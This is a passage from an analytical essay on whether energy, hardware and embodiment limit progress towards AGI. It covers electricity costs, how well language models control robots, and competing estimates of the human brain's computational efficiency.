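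That comparison slightly overstates AI's share, because 30 GW is what the chips would draw if they all ran at full load. Epoch AI notes elsewhere that AI data centres typically average 60–80% of their power capacity. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) instead uses the International Energy Agency's consumption figure for AI-focused data centres, which was 155 TWh in 2025, or 0.49% of the world's electricity. On that figure, the remaining growth is between 20 and 60 times. Either way, the correction removes less than one order of magnitude from Forethought's total, but it matters a good deal for the next few years. If AI's electricity use doubled every year from 2025, it would pass 10% of present world generation in a little over four years and 30% in about six.

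After that, AI could grow only as fast as the energy supply, and Forethought relies on the 3,000-fold increase from solar power. Applied to electricity, that means about 11,000 terawatts. To generate that much, panels that convert a fifth of the sunlight falling on them would have to intercept more than half of the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface, including the oceans. This may be a fair statement of what physics permits, but it could not serve as a plan.

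Without the software estimate and the planet-wide solar panels, CMOS efficiency could still rise 200-fold and AI's share of electricity at least 20-fold. Together these gains allow about 4,000 times as much computation. If training keeps its present share of that computation, the reducible error could halve twice. This is far less than one would expect from 23 orders of magnitude, but it is enough to answer the claim that physics will stop scaling within two years.

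Arguing from physical bounds does not answer Dettmers's complaint about cost. Its main weakness is that we cannot infer from the distance to a limit how quickly anyone can cover it, or at what price. Forethought concedes that progress "could slow long before effective physical limits are reached", and mentions diminishing returns and regulation as possible causes.

### The price of electricity

The argument from price is that electricity would cost little compared with wages. Suppose an AI system that does one person's work draws 1 kilowatt. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs 10 cents an hour, about a seventieth of the American federal minimum wage of $7.25. Even if the system used ten times as much power, the electricity would cost $1 an hour, which would hardly deter an employer.

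One kilowatt is a reasonable but perhaps low figure for present systems. The International Energy Agency estimates, as reported by Our World in Data, that a request to an AI agent that reasons at length uses about 50 watt-hours in the GPUs. Epoch AI's multiplier of 2.5 for the rest of the data centre raises that to 125 watt-hours, so 1 kilowatt covers eight such requests an hour. An agent that handled a hundred requests an hour would use $1.25 worth of electricity in that hour.

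Electricity is also cheap compared with the chips. If a chip that accounts for 1 kilowatt costs $20,000 and lasts four years, the chip costs 57 cents per hour and its electricity costs 10 cents. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the total by only 15%. Ostrovsky concludes that operators who can pay for chips can probably pay for power.

The same is true of training. A 10²⁶ FLOP run on H100s uses about 100 GWh of electricity for the whole site, which costs roughly $10 million. If the run costs $1 billion in total, electricity is 1% of that. So if further scaling becomes unaffordable, as Dettmers says it will, the electricity bill cannot be the main reason.

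All these calculations assume that an AI system can already do the work with a modest amount of computation. Forethought's figure of 10²⁴ FLOP for a human lifetime of learning, spread over thirty years, comes to about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly the peak speed of one H100. At 5% utilisation, sustaining that speed would take twenty H100s. Together with the rest of the data centre, they would draw about 35 kilowatts, which costs $3.50 an hour. Dettmers's old estimate for the brain implies a million H100s, which would use $70,000 worth of electricity an hour, too much for almost any job to be worth automating. Electricity would cost $25 an hour if one worker's job took 250 kilowatts.

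Cheaper chips would weaken the comparison between electricity and hardware costs. If the $20,000 chip fell to $2,000 without becoming more efficient, the hardware would cost about 6 cents an hour, and electricity would become the larger part of the bill. The comparison with wages would still hold, since the total would be only 16 cents an hour.

Getting enough electricity is a harder problem than paying for it at today's price. Ten cents buys one more kilowatt-hour while AI uses about half a percent of the supply. Machines can work day and night, so each AI worker might do the hours of four people. But a billion AI workers drawing 1 kilowatt each would need 1,000 GW, more than a quarter of the electricity the world generates, and 3.6 billion would need all of it. Long before that point, AI companies would be bidding against factories and households, and the price would depend on how fast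 anyone could build power stations.

The same difficulty applies to training. Halving the reducible error twice more, on the same chips and with the same software, would take about 4,100 times the electricity of a current training run, or 410 TWh, which would cost $41 billion. A few companies might be able to afford that, but the run would use more than two and a half times as much electricity as all AI-focused data centres used in 2025.

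AI companies that are willing to pay for more electricity still have to wait for it. In the United States, the median wait for a new power plant to connect to the grid rose from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023, according to Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*. Manufacturers are also cautious, because they have lost money in earlier booms and do not plan around AGI. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* points out that companies making turbines, transformers and switchgear would need new factories, which at their usual profit margins recover their cost only if demand lasts for 10 to 30 years. An AI company could pay these manufacturers in advance or guarantee to buy their output, and it could afford generous terms because electricity is such a small part of its costs, but the factories would still take years to build.

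### How much slower

Neither Fu nor Forethought expects the present pace to last indefinitely. Together AI's summary of Fu's argument acknowledges "the real constraints we face". On the podcast, he and Dettmers agreed most about the source of AI's impact, which both thought was its usefulness and how widely people adopt it. They also discussed a shift towards smaller, specialised models in 2026, which would make sense if the largest ones were becoming too expensive for most purposes.

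A rough calculation shows how large the slowdown could be. Training compute grows 2.8-fold a year, so a 64-fold increase takes about four years. Suppose AI's share of electricity then stops rising. World generation grew by about 3% from 2024 to 2025, and if that rate continues while chips still become 40% more efficient each year, the next 64-fold increase takes about eleven years. Starting from the H100, CMOS chips have a 200-fold efficiency gain left, which would last about 16 years at 40% a year. If no other technology replaced CMOS, and computation could grow only with the electricity supply, another 64-fold increase would take about 140 years.

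Better software would shorten all of these times without using more electricity, which is why Forethought's speculative software estimate matters so much. But developers find better software largely by running experiments, which also require computation. If computation grows more slowly, software may improve more slowly too, unless AI systems become good enough at research to learn more from each experiment.

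## The case that general intelligence needs a body

Fu and Forethought both write about computers in data centres, where owners can add power lines or cooling. If general intelligence requires a body, it depends on batteries and motors as well as chips, so someone could accept everything in Forethought's table and still doubt that AGI will arrive.

People who connect intelligence with bodies make at least three claims. The learning claim is that a system cannot acquire general intelligence unless it senses and acts in the physical world. The work claim, which is Dettmers's broad definition of AGI, is that a system does not count as generally intelligent until it can do physical work. The weaker tool view is that a body is useful to an AI system, much as a car is useful to a person, but that the system can be generally intelligent without one. Experiments can provide evidence for or against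 the learning claim, whereas the work claim is largely about what "general" should mean.

### Brooks's robots

The best-known advocate of the learning claim is Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory and a founder of the robot maker iRobot. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) writes that Brooks has spent much of his career on the idea that true intelligence emerges from interaction with the physical world. In 1990 most AI programs worked on symbols that a programmer had typed in. A program would be given a description of a monkey in a room with bananas overhead, and would search for a plan to reach them. Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, objected that choosing the description was a large part of the problem. A program that had to decide whether the bananas were rotten would need a quite different description.

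He instead proposed the "physical grounding hypothesis", according to which an intelligent system needs representations tied to the physical world through sensors and motors. He added that "the world is its own best model", because a robot can look again instead of relying on a stored description that may be out of date.

His robot Herbert, which wandered around offices stealing empty soda cans, shows how this works. The program that found cans turned the robot to face one, without signalling to the arm that it was within reach. The arm's own program began to search when it detected that the wheels had stopped. The fingers closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between them, so Herbert would also take a can that a person handed to it. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), Brooks went further and argued that explicit models of the world get in the way of simple intelligent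 behaviour. He thought researchers should first build simple but complete creatures, then add abilities one layer at a time.

Brooks also argues from evolution. By his dates, single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, humans in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago, and writing less than 5,000 years ago. Evolution therefore spent more than 99.9% of the time since the first cells on creatures that sensed, moved and survived without human reasoning. He infers that language and reasoning are fairly simple once an animal can get around in a changing environment.

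The same dates also fit the opposite reading, that symbols were the key invention because everything sped up after they appeared. Brooks rejects this reading, arguing that robots with symbolic programs performed worse than his. That was a reasonable comparison of the robots of 1990, but it is weak evidence about machines in general. The time evolution took is also a poor measure of difficulty, because evolution was not directed towards reasoning, and engineers need not build abilities in the order animals acquired them.

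Another problem with applying the argument to language models is that Brooks was attacking hand-written symbols. In a footnote, he says that his approach is completely unrelated to neural networks. A language model learns its representations from trillions of words, a possibility he did not consider.

Brooks accepts that his hypothesis is empirical. In *Building Brains for Bodies*, Brooks and Stein (1993) planned a good test of it, a humanoid robot that would learn to "think" by building on its bodily experience to do increasingly abstract tasks. More than thirty years later, no robot has reached advanced abstract reasoning this way. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, but its supporters still lack the demonstration they hoped for.

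### Moravec's observation

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, noticed that machines are worse at perception and movement than at reasoning. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he recalls that when researchers at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their computers in the early 1970s, the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. They did much worse than a six-month-old child, while the researchers' reasoning programs did about as well as college freshmen. When he wrote, two desk-sized computers from Carnegie Mellon already ranked among the world's top hundred chess players.

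Brooks supports the learning claim by citing Moravec's earlier argument that mobility, sharp vision and survival skills are a necessary basis for true intelligence. But the observation about blocks and freshmen suggests the reverse, because if a program can reason like a freshman and cannot pick up a block, at least that much reasoning does not depend on picking up blocks. The observation does predict that machines will master office work before housework, which is roughly what has happened.

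It therefore fits the work claim better. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) warned that even if computers soon handled most of our need for information, an even larger number of essential physical tasks would remain, including construction, repair, cleaning and transport.

### World models and video

Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern neural networks, has a more recent reason for doubting that language is enough. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed building AI around a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next and how an action would change it. A system with a good world model could compare the predicted results of several actions and carry out the best one. LeCun wants the network to predict an abstract summary of the next scene instead of every pixel, because details such as the movement of individual leaves are unpredictable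 and mostly irrelevant. Google DeepMind and Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs also work on world models, with different designs.

LeCun has supported the programme with a rough calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry 20 megabytes per second, the child has received about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes. A language model trained on 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each has received 2 × 10¹³ bytes, about a fiftieth as much. The comparison counts raw data, but most of what the eye receives repeats what it received a moment earlier, so the gap in useful information must be much smaller.

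Even if LeCun is right about language, his calculation is about sight, and a network can learn from video without having a body. Meta's V-JEPA 2, a world model from 2025 that follows his design, learned from more than a million hours of internet video. After further training on only about 62 hours of recordings from robot arms, less than 0.01% of its training data by duration, it could plan how to pick up and move objects in unfamiliar laboratories.

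Robots may also need fewer senses than their designers expected. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of robot challenges says he thought inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would need a sense of force. The company Physical Intelligence did both with cameras alone, by training on more demonstrations. The skill still came from people with bodies, who supplied the demonstrations by operating the robots remotely, hundreds of times per task.

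### How much the evidence for embodiment supports

In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Subhomoy Bakshi (2026), a lawyer in New Delhi, lists 23 requirements that he thinks any general intelligence must meet. Embodiment is one of the six he examines closely, and he separates a strong version of the learning claim from a moderate one. The strong version is that a system without a body cannot achieve general intelligence. Although Bakshi is generally sceptical that scaling alone can produce AGI, he writes that this claim "goes beyond the available evidence". He defends only the moderate version, that bodily experience provides cognitive structures that a system cannot get from language alone.

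Much of Bakshi's evidence comes from studies of people. George Lakoff and Mark Johnson argued that we build abstract concepts out of bodily ones, as when we speak of "grasping" an idea. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described patients who could still reason logically but made poor decisions, apparently because signals from the body no longer influenced their choices. Bakshi acknowledges that humans are the only example of general intelligence we have, so it is hard to tell which of our features are necessary for it and which are accidents of our history.

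He also points out that robot foundation models reverse the order of human development. They usually start from a network trained on text and images from the internet and learn to move afterwards, whereas a child handles cups long before learning the word "cup". This is an objection only if the order matters, and it will turn out not to matter if such systems eventually handle cups as well as people do.

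In 2026, AI systems that had learned without bodies solved famous open problems in mathematics. This is strong evidence against any version of the learning claim that says a thinker must have moved around in the world before it can do advanced abstract thought. A defender could answer that the models learned from mathematicians' writing, which already contains what mathematicians learned through their bodies. That may be true, but it would mean a machine can get those lessons from text and does not need a body of its own.

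A better answer is that grounding matters least in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof without looking at the world. The moderate claim could still be true for other tasks, most obviously controlling a robot. Brooks predicted that without careful physical grounding, a system's symbols would not match its sensors and motors. According to the forum post *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?*, he later told the writer Samuel Greengard that language had nothing to do with the hard problems of robotics.

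### A language model in control of a humanoid

Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, tested this directly in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). It gave leading language models control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The models worked as coding agents, writing and running programs to move the robot.

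For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts, each in a new scene, and could write notes and code as it went. The testers kept only those files, so the model could carry forward only what it had written down. They then scored it on ten further scenes with different rooms, lighting, layouts and details, giving it a fresh copy of the files for each attempt.

In three of the tasks, the model had to work out an answer and then carry it out: play a melody on a toy piano, give checkmate in one move, and add a number on an abacus. The other seven were carrying a box to a shelf, putting a dish into a dishwasher rack, loading laundry into a washing machine, fitting a part onto a cart, pouring water through a coffee dripper, watering plants, and walking to a goal without disturbing packages.

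OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41. With partial credit, Astra scored 71.0 out of 100. It succeeded in all 40 attempts at the piano, abacus, cart and walking tasks, but in only 21 of 60 attempts at the other six tasks. Every model completed every walk.

No model got any laundry into the machine. In 90 attempts, the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack. Dettmers gave emptying a dishwasher as an example of a job not worth automating, but the models mostly failed at the simpler job of putting in one dish.

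The results go against Brooks's remark about language. A system built mainly for text, images and code walked a humanoid across rooms and fitted parts with its hands after five practice attempts. Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI's training data included recordings of robots, but a general-purpose model clearly helps a lot with controlling one. The failures fit the moderate claim better, since loading laundry takes little reasoning but much skill in handling soft, tangled objects.

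Another simulated contest, RoboColiseum, produced a similar division. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that four language models beat specialised robot models at following instructions and understanding space. All four lost to a specialised model at general manipulation, which included opening doors and pouring. One model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. When the testers told it to hold the handles, it immediately lifted the pot with both hands, so part of what it had lacked could be supplied in words.

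In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) found a gap between what models say and what they do with a robot. Five Claude models almost always behaved well when they read descriptions of six everyday situations, but they often misunderstood their surroundings in simulated versions of these situations. In the simulation, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so this rate is not an estimate of how often a robot would make that mistake in a home.

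### What a simulation leaves out

A simulator calculates friction, contact and the flow of water from simplified equations, and a program can succeed or fail because of those simplifications. Bakshi cites 2018 work by Peng and colleagues in which controllers trained across many randomly varied simulations still transferred imperfectly to a real robot. A simulated humanoid also has no battery to drain and no motors to overheat, so Astra's 61 successes have no bearing on whether a robot could keep working through a shift.

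A simulator can also pause while a model computes, but a real robot that is losing its balance keeps falling. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), another Chinese report, describes an attempt to have GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version, directly control a walking four-legged robot at 50 commands per second, or one every 20 milliseconds. The model was too slow, and the run lasted five seconds.

Models score lower in tests on physical robots than in the humanoid simulation, though the tasks are different. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that the robotics company XDOF had models control two-armed robots through 16 tasks, 30 times each. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% of attempts, while GPT-6 Astra had succeeded in 19.6% two months earlier. The newer model also tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt. No model had spread out the T-shirt in 143 earlier attempts.

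Precision makes a large difference to how well a model controls a robot. In the tests that 机器之心 describes, GPT-6 Astra put a red block into a bowl 19 times out of 20, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot only 2 times out of 20. The same model had painted a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a robot arm that cost about $150. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, notes that the painting took five iterations, and small errors matter less in painting than in fitting a puzzle piece.

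Robots are improving fast enough that any list of their failures may soon be out of date. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks the share of tasks, across five robot benchmarks, on which the best system succeeds in at least four attempts out of five. That share rose from a quarter in August 2026 to 43% by November. Language models now hold the top two places in its ranking, ahead of every system designed for robots. Playground sells evaluations, so it has a reason to make the field sound exciting, but it also says that most real-robot tasks remain unsolved.

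### A body as a tool

These results support the tool view most. If a model can learn to control a robot in a few attempts, the robot looks more like another device that software can operate. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, predicts that AI agents will use physical robots much as they already use digital tools. Its author admits that models are slow to issue commands and less reliable than established robot systems, but suspects that both problems are temporary.

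Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, show how quickly language models can improve at operating robots. In August 2025, teams of Anthropic employees who were not robotics experts tried to make a robot dog perform various tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the tasks alone because it got stuck on connecting to the robot. Less than a year later, Claude Opus 4.7 did everything the human teams had completed, without help and about 20 times faster than the fastest team. The researchers add that language models are still far from solving robotics.

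How well a model can operate a robot depends a lot on how the two are connected. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that models mostly fail when they must control the joints directly, but can complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervise a pre-trained controller. In the robot-arm experiments with GPT-6 Astra, the model set the hand's target position, and ordinary software calculated the joint angles needed to reach it. Epoch AI likewise expects off-the-shelf models to handle the cognitive parts of robot tasks, such as deciding where objects belong and tracking progress through a plan.

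This division of labour counts against the learning claim, because the knowledge about bodies can be in a separate and fairly narrow program. It does not settle the question, since handling laundry or puzzle pieces may require the two parts to work together much more closely.

### Whether physical work belongs in the definition

None of this refutes the work claim. If AGI means the ability to do what people do, a model that can prove theorems but cannot do the laundry is not AGI. Bakshi's definition, the capacity to acquire competence in any domain of tasks given enough time and information, also seems to include physical tasks.

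The claim is ambiguous, though, because it could be about intelligence or about the means to act. A paralysed engineer cannot lift a wrench, but we do not call her less intelligent for that. By the same standard, we could ask whether an AI system would be able to operate a suitable body if it had one. A simulator or a borrowed robot arm is enough to test that, and the robot's battery life does not affect the result.

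Dettmers is thinking about the economy, where it matters whether a system has the hardware to do a job. An employer who needs a roof repaired gains nothing from a system that could repair it only with a robot that doesn't exist. On this reading, AGI requires hardware that can do the job at an acceptable price, and weak motors or short battery life would count against a system. The reading is legitimate, but it makes AGI partly a mechanical engineering achievement, so failing to reach it would not show that neural networks had stopped becoming more intelligent.

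### What each claim implies for power and heat

If the learning claim is true, robots must gather experience, but they need not carry the computers that learn from it. A robot that draws 500 watts for 16,000 hours, as long as a four-year-old has been awake, would use 8 megawatt-hours. The data centre for a frontier training run uses about 100 gigawatt-hours, more than 12,000 times as much. A million hours of robot experience would use half a percent of the training run's energy. Energy would therefore hardly limit this kind of learning, although the cost of the robots and their human supervisors might.

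Time could be a tighter limit if a system had to learn in stages that build on each other, as children do. One robot running around the clock would need about 22 months to reach 16,000 hours, plus time for charging. Engineers could then copy the trained network to any number of machines, including ones without bodies. The robot's limits would delay general intelligence without capping it, unless a mind must stay connected to a body to keep working. Brooks's robots needed that connection because they used the world in place of stored knowledge.

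Those robots also needed very little computation. Two of them, toy cars called Tom and Jerry, avoided obstacles and chased moving objects with a single chip of 256 logic gates running at a few hundred steps per second. Herbert had 24 slow processors, which used little power and so suited a robot that carried its own batteries. If intelligence did grow out of reflexes that need so little computation, power would be less of an obstacle to it than Dettmers thinks. Someone who wants to combine Brooks's view with Dettmers's must explain why an embodied mind would need a lot of computation, and the most likely explanation is that collecting soda cans, as Herbert did, is much easier than most paid work.

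The work claim makes a robot's own limits matter most, at least on the economic reading. A working robot needs energy for its motors and decisions fast enough to keep its balance and grip. A data centre can do the slow planning while a small chip in the robot handles the fast corrections, but the robot itself must supply the force to lift a box. On that reading, a shortage of energy on board would limit AGI itself.

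On the tool view, the same shortage would limit only how much physical work AI systems do. They could keep improving at mathematics, software and robot design in data centres, subject to limits on chips and electricity. Someone who holds this view can accept everything Dettmers says about the cost of robots and still expect AGI.

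## What the brain's 20 watts shows

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, which is enough to control a body and do mathematics. People who expect AGI cite this as proof that physics allows general intelligence on very little power. Sceptics cite the same figure as evidence that machines are inefficient, because a single H100 GPU draws up to 700 watts and cannot do most of what a person can.

The first inference is sound but modest. The brain proves that some arrangement of matter can produce general intelligence, but not that engineers can build one out of silicon. In the comment about heat, tim_dettmers added that nobody could manufacture a chip as dense as the brain even if they could cool it, because memory with only a few extra layers is barely economical to produce. The brain is no evidence against that claim. The second inference depends on how much computation the brain does on 20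 watts, which nobody has measured.

### Twenty watts in FLOP per joule

The most careful estimate is in Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. One method counts signals. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each receives a spike (a neuron's electrical pulse) 0.1 to 1 times per second, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ events per second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for each event gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough.

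Dividing these figures by 20 watts gives efficiencies in FLOP per joule. The table compares the results with the H100's 16-bit peak of 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule and with a hypothetical 2026 chip that has followed the trend Epoch AI reports. After four years of improvement at 40% a year, such a chip would reach about 5.5 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, if the whole gain applies to 16-bit arithmetic. The last column uses 2.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule, which *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) assumes for chips in actual use. This is 18% of the H100's peak, close to the utilisation that Fu complains about.

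| Brain's computation (FLOP per second) | FLOP per joule at 20 watts | Relative to H100 peak | Relative to a 2026 chip on trend | Relative to chips in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 5 × 10¹¹ | 0.36 | 0.09 | 2 |
| 10¹⁴ | 5 × 10¹² | 3.6 | 0.9 | 20 |
| 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹³ | 36 | 9 | 200 |
| 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 3,600 | 910 | 20,000 |

An H100 at its peak is already more efficient than a brain on the lowest estimate of the brain's computation, while the brain is thousands of times more efficient on the highest. The choice of estimate affects the comparison far more than the choice of chip, so a claim that the brain is more efficient than computers by some factor, given without the estimate behind it, mostly reflects assumptions about neurons.

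Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, argues for the second row. He thinks Carlsmith was too cautious about how often synapses receive spikes, and that one operation per spike is enough because much of what a neuron does with its inputs resembles simple AND and OR logic. He would also divide the estimate by perhaps another hundred, because a program could run the brain's learning algorithm directly instead of imitating neurons. He admits he doesn't justify that number.

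Whether the inefficiency matters also depends on which row of the table is right. Carlsmith's central figure is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which would use $3.50 of electricity an hour according to the earlier comparison with wages. At 10¹⁷ the bill would be $350 an hour, more than almost any job pays. Someone who accepts the central figure can therefore agree that chips are hundreds of times less energy-efficient than brains and still expect employers to use them.

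### Energy for the same task

Comparing the energy that people and machines use for the same work avoids counting the brain's FLOP. At Ostrovsky's figure of 10¹⁴ FLOP for a chatbot answer, chips now in use need 400 joules, which would run a brain for 20 seconds. Few people could write the answer that quickly, so most people's brains would use more energy than the chips.

Agents use much more energy. The International Energy Agency's figure for a long agent request is 50 watt-hours, enough to run a brain for two and a half hours. But this compares the GPUs alone with the brain alone. The brain uses 20% of a resting person's calories, according to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, so the whole person runs on about 100 watts. With Epoch AI's allowance for the rest of the data centre, the request takes 125 watt-hours, as much as the person uses in 75 minutes. An agent that saves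 someone an afternoon of work with a few such requests therefore uses about as much energy as the person would in that time.

Machines compare worst with the brain in the energy they use to learn. A brain running at 20 watts uses 5.3 megawatt-hours in 30 years, while a frontier training run uses about 100 gigawatt-hours, or 19,000 times as much. But a company can train a model once and run many copies of it, whereas every child has to learn from scratch. Divided among a billion users, the training energy comes to 0.1 kilowatt-hours each. The 30-year figure also leaves out whatever evolution contributed to the brain before birth.

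These comparisons cover only tasks that machines can do. Energy use per load is not a meaningful measure for a robot that cannot load a washing machine.

### The cost of copying a brain

*The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (Stiefel and Coggan, 2023) makes the most extreme claim about how much energy machines waste. It starts from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. Simulating 10 million neurons took about 1.46 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and 270 kilowatts. One second of brain activity took more than eight hours to simulate, about 30,000 times longer than in a living brain.

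They scale this up by a factor of 10 for a whole mouse brain and another 1,000 for a human one, which gives 2.7 gigawatts against the 12 watts they assign to a real brain. They put the ratio at 9 × 10⁸ and multiply it by 30,000 to correct for the slow speed. That makes the brain 2.7 × 10¹³ times as efficient as a computer. (The division is wrong, since 2.7 gigawatts over 12 watts is 2.25 × 10⁸. Their later figures are therefore four times too high, which hardly matters at this scale.)

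The ratio then goes into what they call the Erasi equation:

E_ASI = E_brain × f × G × s

Here E_ASI is the power a superintelligence would need, E_brain is 12 watts, and f is the efficiency ratio. G is the number of people whose combined intelligence it must match, and s is the margin by which it must beat them. The paper sets s at 3 because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of ours. If G is eight billion, E_ASI is 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts, about 2% of the Sun's output. If G is one, E_ASI is 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States.

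The brain's 12 watts have no effect on these answers because they cancel out. Stiefel and Coggan divide the simulation's power by 12 watts to get f, and the equation then multiplies f by 12 watts. The result is the power needed to run one very detailed simulation at full speed, multiplied by G and s.

Running that simulation at full speed and human scale would take 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP per second. By Landauer's limit, a brain using 20 watts at body temperature can erase at most 6.7 × 10²¹ bits per second. The simulation would therefore perform about 65 arithmetic operations for every bit the brain could erase, so most of its computation must go into describing the physics of neurons rather than reproducing what they compute. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan* (2020) records Carlsmith's discussion of this use of Landauer's limit with Kaplan, the physicist who led the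 2020 work on scaling laws.

The same bound counts against Dettmers's old estimate of 10²¹ FLOP per second. At that rate, the brain could make fewer than seven erasures per operation, while even a 4-bit multiplication on a chip needs at least 30 switches. A computer that imitated the brain inefficiently might still need 10²¹ FLOP per second, but the brain itself almost certainly doesn't do that much arithmetic.

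Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, explained the general mistake in *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (2016), seven years before the Erasi equation appeared. He was answering the physicist Lawrence Krauss, who had written that a computer matching the human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, and that reducing this to the brain's level would take about 120 years. Sandberg calculated that 10 terawatts would power 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second at the average efficiency of the computers then in use. Good GPUs of the time could have done the same work on 16 gigawatts, and H100s could do it on about 290 megawatts.

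Sandberg objected mainly to the assumption that a person and a machine need the same energy for the same mental task. A standard detailed model of a neuron takes about 1,200 operations to simulate a millisecond of activity, and a simpler one that reproduces much of the same behaviour takes 13. More important, a machine can do a task without simulating neurons at all. A person takes about an hour to sort a list of a thousand items, because they have to represent each item slowly and redundantly, while a computer takes microseconds. Artificial networks can also use training methods that would be hard to implement in living cells.

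Byrnes gives an example from video games. The Super Nintendo, a console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who wanted an exact emulator struggled to run it at full speed on a 3-gigahertz computer, which is a thousand times faster. But emulators that were good enough to play games on ran on 25-megahertz computers in the 1990s.

Stiefel and Coggan anticipate this objection. They accept that a machine need not copy the brain's structure, but they insist that it must do the same amount of computation, and they allow that leaving out biological detail could reduce this by a factor of a thousand at most. Their only argument for that limit is the complexity of real neurons, and they exclude clever programs by defining them as not truly intelligent. Language models can do a day's skilled programming without simulating biological neurons, so at least some difficult mental work does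 not need the brain's computation.

Stiefel and Coggan also invite readers to try other values in the equation. With Carlsmith's central figure and H100s running at their peak, one brain takes about 700 watts, and a machine three times as capable would take 2 kilowatts instead of 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts. Matching all of humanity three times over would still take 17 terawatts, nearly five times the electricity the world generates. This part of their argument holds up better, but only if a superintelligence must equal eight billion people who spend most of their brainpower on seeing, moving and everyday tasks. Stiefel and Coggan multiply by the full eight billion even though they say that a group's output is not proportional to its size.

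Sandberg concludes that the brain proves only that systems this efficient exist, and that other designs could be far more or far less efficient. This is awkward for optimists too, because we can't assume that machines will ever match the brain's efficiency.

### Whether the brain is near the limit

Jacob Cannell, who writes on LessWrong, argues that ordinary hardware cannot be much more efficient than the brain. He treats each synapse as a small analogue multiplier with roughly 8-bit precision. An analogue signal that precise needs about 100,000 charged particles, so one multiplication takes about 10⁻¹⁵ joules. At 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ multiplications per second, the synapses need between 0.1 and 1 watt. Sending signals along the brain's roughly one million kilometres of wiring takes about another watt. Together these come to at least a tenth of the 10 watts he assigns to the brain, so he concludes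 that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the limit.

A calculation in Sandberg's paper gives the opposite result. If each spike amounts to one irreversible yes-or-no decision, the brain discards 10¹¹ bits per second. At Landauer's limit, that would take less than a billionth of a watt, so the brain uses about 11 orders of magnitude more power than the minimum. The results differ because Cannell counts every multiplication at every synapse as necessary work, while Sandberg counts only the resulting spikes. To choose between them, we would have to know which of the brain's operations matter for thinking.

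A reply on the same forum, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, disputes the physics of Cannell's argument. First, Cannell assumes that a reliable bit uses about 50 times the energy of Landauer's limit, but a machine can in principle recover most of the energy that represents the bit. Second, a multiplier can be digital, and a digital 8-bit multiplication has a theoretical minimum of about 0.3 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 for Cannell's synapse. Third, moving a bit requires no minimum amount of energy. A hard drive coasting through space, for example, carries its data any distance without using energy.

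Like Forethought's estimate for chips, the digital minimum leaves out most of the information a real multiplier erases. By Ho and colleagues' figures, an ordinary 8-bit multiplier would need between 20 and 430 electronvolts. This is still well below 6,000 electronvolts, but it excludes the wires inside the multiplier, which Cannell thinks use most of the energy.

Cannell answered that he meant conventional computers, which do not recover their energy, and agreed that he should have said so every time. With that qualification, his claim is about the limits of engineering rather than the second law of thermodynamics, so practical superconducting wires or reversible logic could overturn it.

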